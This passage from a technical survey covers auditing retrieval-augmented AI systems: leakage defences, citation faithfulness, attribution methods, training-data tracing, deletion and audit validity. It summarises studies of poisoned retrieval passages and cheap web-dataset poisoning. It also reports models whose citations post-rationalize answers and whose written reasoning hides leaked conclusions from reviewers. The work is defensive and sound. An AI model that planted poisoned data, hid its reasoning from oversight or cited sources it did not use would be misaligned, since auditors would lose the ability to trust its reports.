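| Also an estimate of what the adversary knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| The list, a shared history and a vote in which any agent can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

GPT-5 needed only past queries and a list of sensitive combinations to block most leaks, but these hardly helped the other two models. Estimating what the adversary knew worked for all three, but it also blocked some harmless requests. Sharing histories and voting blocked nearly as many leaks and let more harmless requests through. This suggests that a retrieval system should check everything a user or agent has received so far, not just the latest set of documents.

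The adversary had a correct plan for every scenario, so a real adversary might succeed less often. Patil and colleagues also told the agents in the more successful defences which combinations were sensitive. An operator may not have this information, and listing every dangerous combination is much of the problem.

Even a history of everything the system has returned doesn't include what the user learned elsewhere. Two users can also ask one question each and compare answers. If the system doesn't require a login, the operator may not know which queries came from the same person.

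As with rare bad documents in a corpus, most flags would be false. If one retrieved set in 100,000 is hazardous, and a check catches 95% of the hazardous sets but wrongly flags 1% of the others, blocking every flagged set would withhold about 1,000 harmless answers from users for each hazard it stops.

A check on the documents also can't detect weakened refusals, since the documents are safe. To detect those, the operator has to check the answer too. An answer is shorter than a retrieved set, and a program needs to judge only the answer's claims, not everything the documents could support. The 90% agreement between people and the TOP-Bench judge is only weak evidence that this works, because the judge was checking for a known conclusion, which a program in a live system wouldn't have.

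These checks protect users as queries arrive, but even if a million sets of documents pass, the next one could be harmful. An auditor can measure how well the checks work by planting hazardous sets among ordinary ones.

### Facts that a model combines in its weights

Removing the retrieval corpus wouldn't remove compositional hazards, because a model can also combine facts from separate training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Afterwards, without writing out intermediate steps, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, even though no training example named it. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models learning complex patterns.

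This limits what developers can achieve by filtering training data. A filter that checks documents one at a time, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would likely keep a document that only gives the distance between two cities. Every document could pass the filter, and the model could still learn what they imply together.

With model weights, the auditor has no retrieved set to inspect. Questioning the model can confirm that it knows the conclusion, but failing to elicit it proves little, as with anything else in the weights. The auditor also can't test the documents by adding them one at a time, because the model has already learned from all of them. The direct equivalent would be to train several models on different selections of documents, which is far more expensive than changing a prompt.

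Weights may still be less of a risk for facts that appear on only a few pages. Chen and colleagues also asked five models without web access about the thirty researchers. Some models refused most of the requests, and no model was correct on more than 7% of the facts it supplied. Presumably the models had learned too little about these people to combine anything. Newer models might do better, and the result doesn't apply to facts that occur often in training data.

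Reading a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal which facts it combined. Qiao and colleagues compared 4,000 answers with the reasoning that preceded them. Of the 3,257 answers that leaked a conclusion, 402 (about 12%) followed reasoning that didn't reveal it. An auditor who reads only the reasoning can therefore miss conclusions that appear in the answer. The models had the fragments in their prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how they combine facts from their weights.

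A hazard can also be split between the corpus and the weights. Suppose the operator deletes the list of trial participants' names from the corpus, but the model learned it during training. A query then retrieves only the results listed by participant number, and a check of the retrieved set finds nothing wrong, but the model can still match those results to names. An auditor could discover this by giving the model only the results and asking about a participant by name, but would first have to suspect that the model had learned the list.

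## Tracing a bad answer, removing its cause and re-checking after updates

Suppose a clinic's AI assistant tells a patient the wrong dose of a drug. If the operator logged the model's complete input, the auditor can open the log and see every document that could have supplied the dose. Ten chunks of 256 words take about ten minutes to read. The auditor then has to establish which of them, if any, caused the answer, because the dose could also have come from the model's weights.

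### Why a citation doesn't prove a cause

Many RAG systems cite a document for each statement, but opening that document to trace a bad answer can mislead, because the model may not have used it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the document was in the retrieved set, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Most evaluations check support and ignore causation. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The text is identical to what the model would write if it had taken the answer from the document, so reading it can't reveal the difference.

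To test for this, they took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, and added each phrase to a document that the model had not cited for it. Then they asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time if that document was relevant to the question, and 12% of the time if it was random.

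*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. Citations moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are lower than 57% partly because they count every statement, including those the model did not repeat.

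Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the cartoon summary, because the added words are in it. The experiment also doesn't establish where the answer came from, but it does show that a model can cite a passage for its wording rather than its evidence. An auditor who opens the cited passage will find the expected words there and probably stop looking.

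Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None improved detectably, though the test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. One was three points worse on the web-based questions. The rewards didn't depend on the citations, so the training didn't favor accurate ones.

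Citations become even less reliable when a system summarises the retrieved passages before the model reads them. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that with one such summariser, the summaries supported 86% of citations but the original passages supported only 12%. Both figures come from an automatic judge that was not calibrated against human readers, so the exact gap is uncertain. An auditor of such a system needs a log of the summaries as well as the original passages.

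### Removing documents and asking again

A more direct test is to remove a document from the prompt, run the question again and see whether the bad answer disappears. Doing this for each document in turn is called leave-one-out. Ten documents need ten runs, or a hundred if each run is done ten times.

*The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) describes a faster version, which keeps the original answer fixed and computes how much less likely that answer becomes without the document. Each document needs only one pass because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The documents keep their original labels, since renumbering them could change the result. The method requires the model's token probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have.

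Removing sources one at a time becomes slow when there are a hundred sentences instead of ten documents. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of sentences and fits a simple model that predicts how likely the answer is, given the sentences that remain. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, even with only 32 random sets.

Two small cases show what these methods can and can't reveal. Suppose the clinic's assistant wrongly answers "take 100 mg". In the first case, document A says to take two tablets and document B wrongly says that a tablet contains 50 mg, so the bad answer depends on both documents. In the second, A and B each say "take 100 mg". The table gives the probability of the bad answer for every combination of documents.

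| Documents in the prompt | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.9 |
| B only | 0 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When both documents are needed, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.9, so their leave-one-out scores add up to 1.8, twice the actual effect. When either document is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score 0 even though they are the only two that contain the error.

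The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both problems. It adds the documents one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one raises the probability when it arrives, and averages the results. Writing v for the probabilities in the table, the value for A is

φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)].

If both documents are needed, A's score is ½(0) + ½(0.9) = 0.45. If either is enough, it is ½(0.9) + ½(0) = 0.45. B gets the same score as A in each case. This result follows from two of the method's defining properties, as listed in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025): the scores must add up to the total effect, and documents that contribute equally to every combination must score equally.

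The equal scores hide what the operator needs to know to repair the system. In the first case, deleting one document is enough, and B is the one to delete because A is correct. In the second, the operator has to delete both. A straight line fitted to the four probabilities also gives 0.45 per document in both cases, so methods that add up separate effects can have the same blind spot. One further number distinguishes the cases:

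v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

It is +0.9 when the documents work only in combination and −0.9 when they duplicate each other. An auditor with two suspect documents can report the whole table.

Ten documents can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many to run for every complaint. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible to compute only for a few documents. It also states that its method assumes the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

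The auditor can repair a bad answer without scoring every document. They remove documents one at a time until the bad answer stops, then put each one back in turn and leave out only those that make it return. This takes at most about 20 conditions and finds a set of documents whose removal stops the bad answer, though it may not be the smallest such set.

Duplicates are common enough for this to matter. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out that real systems don't necessarily filter out sentences with the same meaning, so leave-one-out trades robustness for speed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes another experiment, which duplicated a retrieved item word for word. This changed the attribution but not the overall accuracy.

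Tests of attribution methods may also contain too few duplicates. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark whose designers masked one part of a page at a time and discarded ambiguous questions. The benchmark kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once in the source, but only 11 of the 30 whose answer had a copy elsewhere. A method could therefore score well on the benchmark without handling the second case in the table.

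Even without duplicates, removing a source is a fairly weak way to detect whether the model used it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well several measures separate sources that a model used from sources that it merely cited. Each score is the chance that a measure ranks a used source above an unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. Methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, scored between 0.59 and 0.67. Comparing the model's predictions at the single disputed token, with and without the retrieved text, scored 0.79, probably because only one token in a sentence about a dose may depend on the source. But this comparison removes all the retrieved text at once, so it indicates whether the answer depended on the documents but not which document was responsible.

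### Tracing a poisoned passage

Tracing is easier when someone has planted a specific false statement. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) locates the responsible words inside a chunk using only the logged prompt and queries to the model. The method masks up to five chunks, one at a time, and finds the one whose absence most weakens the bad answer. It then does the same for sentences in that chunk and for phrases within the most influential sentences. Finally, it halves the chosen phrase repeatedly to find the shortest part that still matters. If the bad answer persists, the method keeps the mask in place and searches again, up to three times in all, so it can find some duplicates that leave-one-out would miss.

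Cui and Liu tested it with six models and five kinds of poisoning, using questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and MS-MARCO. They used F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match, to measure the overlap between the words it identified and the planted words.

| Method | F1 on NQ | F1 on MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Liu's method | 0.860–0.978 | 0.694–0.955 |
| Earlier methods that flag whole chunks | 0.032–0.142 | 0.056–0.344 |

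The earlier methods were bound to score badly, because a planted statement is a small part of a chunk. Cui and Liu adapted three of them to pick out phrases, and these versions scored between 0.31 and 0.82 on NQ with the open models, so part of the advantage over them remains.

These scores cover only answers that matched planted text. On MS-MARCO, between 27% and 48% of the open models' responses matched none of it. GPT-5-mini declined to answer so often that at most 6.4% of its NQ responses were traceable. Real complaints will include both unmatched answers and refusals. The search also starts only if the bad answer is found in a retrieved chunk, so a compositional hazard might never trigger it.

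The method depends on a complete record. Cui and Liu log the retrieved chunks with their identifiers, the subset that the system put in the prompt, the position of each chunk there, and the full prompt and answer. Without this record, the auditor would have to run the search again, perhaps on an index that has since changed.

### Looking for causes in training data

When a bad answer comes from the weights, the auditor has no short list of possible sources to check. Researchers who have the training data can use two main kinds of tool to trace it.

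Influence functions estimate what would happen if a document had counted slightly more or less in training. For a question x, an answer y and a training document z, the score is

I(z) = ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(z).

Each ∇ term is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how much a small increase in that weight would raise the probability of the text. If the lists for the answer and the document point the same way, training more on the document would make the answer more likely. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse corrects for weights that can compensate for each other. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

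In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scored training documents by their estimated influence on a model's output, for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Scoring every document would have taken too much computation, so they narrowed down the candidates first. The scores estimate the effect of small changes near the trained weights, which may differ from the effect of retraining without the document.

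Duplicates cause the same trouble in training data as in a retrieved set. If 500 training documents give the same wrong dose, removing any one would barely change the model, so each may have a small score even though together they caused the answer.

OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a much simpler method. It finds long and unusual stretches of a model's response that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens within seconds, using an index that works much like the suffix array described earlier. It covers the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data.

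The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the matching documents as causes. "August 15, 1769" occurs in many documents about Napoleon, and a match doesn't show which of them mattered or whether the model would have answered differently without any one of them. A cause may also share no words with the answer. The model that identified Paris from distances between cities had never seen a training example that named Paris. OLMoTrace shows exactly where a text occurs, but an auditor needs an experiment to establish a cause.

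To confirm that suspected documents caused a bad answer, a researcher would have to train the model again without them. *TokenSmith* (Khan, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) makes preparing the data for this much easier. The software finds the text that a model saw at a given training step and edits the prepared training data directly. Without it, changing a few examples in a corpus of 500 billion tokens might mean processing the whole corpus again, which can take more than a day. TokenSmith made 100 insertions in a corpus of a million documents in under half a second. But the training run still costs as much as before, so hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model to investigate one bad answer. With a retrieval corpus, the same test only requires removing the document from the prompt and running the query again.

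### What deletion removes

Asai and colleagues argue that operators can exclude particular texts by removing them from the retrieval corpus, which lowers the risk that the model will reproduce them. Deletion is exact for the copy that the operator deletes. It says nothing about a second copy on another site, a paraphrase, a translation or a summary that the system made last week. The model may also know the same thing from its weights. A careful repair would go as follows:

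1. Search for copies of the passage, first by exact text and then by meaning, and read the matches.
2. Delete the source files together with their chunks and embeddings, so that the next indexing run doesn't restore them.
3. Clear stored answers, summaries and any conversation histories that the system can search.
4. Ask the original question again through the whole system, in several wordings.
5. Ask it with no documents, to find out whether the weights also give the bad answer.
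6. Check other questions that used the deleted documents, since they may have contained correct information too.

Masking a chunk in an old prompt can't replace step 4, because deleting the chunk from the corpus moves the eleventh result into the top ten, and that result may contain the same error. Step 5 matters because the weights may contain an error that retrieval was hiding. If the model gives the wrong dose without any documents, the operator can add a correct document, but the error may return whenever the retriever fails to find that document.

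Removing the error from the weights requires unlearning, which often leaves knowledge that resurfaces later. Zhao and colleagues designed their limited-memory models to avoid this by keeping facts in a database. They compared the two approaches on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The task was to forget ten of the authors (5%) without losing the rest.

TOFU compares the resulting model with one that never saw those authors. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference (p above 0.05). Zhao and colleagues deleted the ten authors' entries from the database without changing any weights. The model passed, with no loss of general performance. They compared this with NPO, an unlearning method that adjusts the weights to make the unwanted answers less likely. NPO reduced general performance and damaged knowledge the model was supposed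 to keep.

This is a clear advantage for the database, but TOFU is a favourable test because its invented authors appear nowhere else in the training data. A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, and the annotating model may have failed to mark some of them. Passing also means only that the test detected no difference.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their models with the database switched off, which is like deleting every entry at once. The figures are for models with 382 million parameters.

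| Model | Supported statements in biographies | Missing facts filled in correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Limited-memory model, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Limited-memory model, no database | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Without a database, the model filled in 38.5% of the missing facts. Some of those may be good guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. An operator who deletes an entry therefore still has to test the model to check that the fact is gone.

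Deletion can also produce a new error. The database accepts approximate matches above a similarity threshold, so if someone deleted Napoleon's birth date, a lookup for it might return Napoleon II's instead. The logged lookup at least makes this kind of mistake easy to trace. The experiments used small models, and nobody has yet shown that the design works as well in models as large as current commercial ones.

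### How long an audit stays valid

A released weight file doesn't change. If its hash matches the one in the audit report, the auditor's measurements still apply years later, although new methods may reveal behaviour that the audit missed. Customers who use a model through an online service need the company to promise them a fixed version. A retrieval corpus that takes in live pages can change within an hour of the audit.

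Content that changes between review and use is a known risk. People who download an image dataset such as LAION-5B from its list of links receive whatever is at each address that day, which may not be what the curators saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that in 2022 someone could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. The paper recommended publishing a hash of every item so that downloaders can reject anything that has changed, although this also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized image.

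Hashes are useful for checking a dataset because there is a reviewed copy to compare it with. A system that searches the live web has no such copy, and its operator wants the pages to change because the system searches for current information. The operator can hash each page when the system fetches it, which helps trace a bad answer later but doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the page.

The rate of change gives a rough idea of how fast an audit loses its value. If a random 1% of documents changes each day, about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) will have changed at least once after 30 days. But one new page can determine an answer, so the operator should also measure how much of what users receive is new. The operator can calculate this from the logs by dividing the number of retrieved chunks each day that were added or changed since the audit by the total number retrieved that day. An audit has kept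 much more of its value if the documents it covered still make up 99% of results than if they make up 60%, even if the corpus grew by the same amount in both cases.

### Checking only what changed

An operator can't repeat a full audit every night but can reuse much of the work. The Slovak audit's rules, for example, run on each new crawl without a language model. Each traced error can also become a permanent test containing the question, its rewordings and the wrong answer that must not return.

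A complete replay of the high-stakes questions isn't necessary either. Suppose the operator has stored the embeddings of 10,000 such queries, along with the score of the tenth result for each. When 10,000 new chunks arrive, a program can compare every chunk with every query, which takes 100 million comparisons, or seconds of computing. Only the queries for which a new chunk would enter the top ten need another run through the language model. Queries that had retrieved a deleted or edited chunk need one too. (This works for a retriever that compares single vectors. If the system also rewrites queries or re-ranks results, the program should use a lower cut-off and let the full system decide.)

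The operator can run the same comparison before adding a document to the index. A page that would appear for a question about drug doses can wait for a human reviewer, while a page that matches none of the stored queries goes straight in. Reviewers can then focus on the documents that could do the most harm, and there are fewer false flags because fewer documents need judging. The check can miss a document that would appear only for a question outside the stored queries. It can also admit two documents on different days that are hazardous only together, unless the operator tests each new chunk alongside the old ones it would be retrieved with.

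Version pinning means that users search a frozen copy of the corpus while new documents collect in a separate one. The operator tests the new copy, switches users to it if it passes, and keeps the old one in case they need to switch back. Each version should include the extractor, the embedding model and the prompt template as well as the documents. If the log records the version used for every answer, the auditor can investigate a complaint from last month by rerunning the query on the same version.

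Pinning also delays corrections. If a clinic updates its corpus weekly, a notice that withdraws a dangerous dose may take seven days to reach patients. The clinic therefore needs a faster route for urgent documents, but anyone who can use it can also add a bad document with less review. Restricting the route to a few people and testing the affected questions within minutes of each change would limit the risk.

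An updated corpus is easier to re-check than updated model weights. An operator can list the documents that differ between two versions of a corpus and re-test the questions they affect. When a developer fine-tunes a model, comparing the old and new weights doesn't reliably show which answers will change, so the auditor can't safely skip any of the old test questions and has to search for hidden behaviour again.
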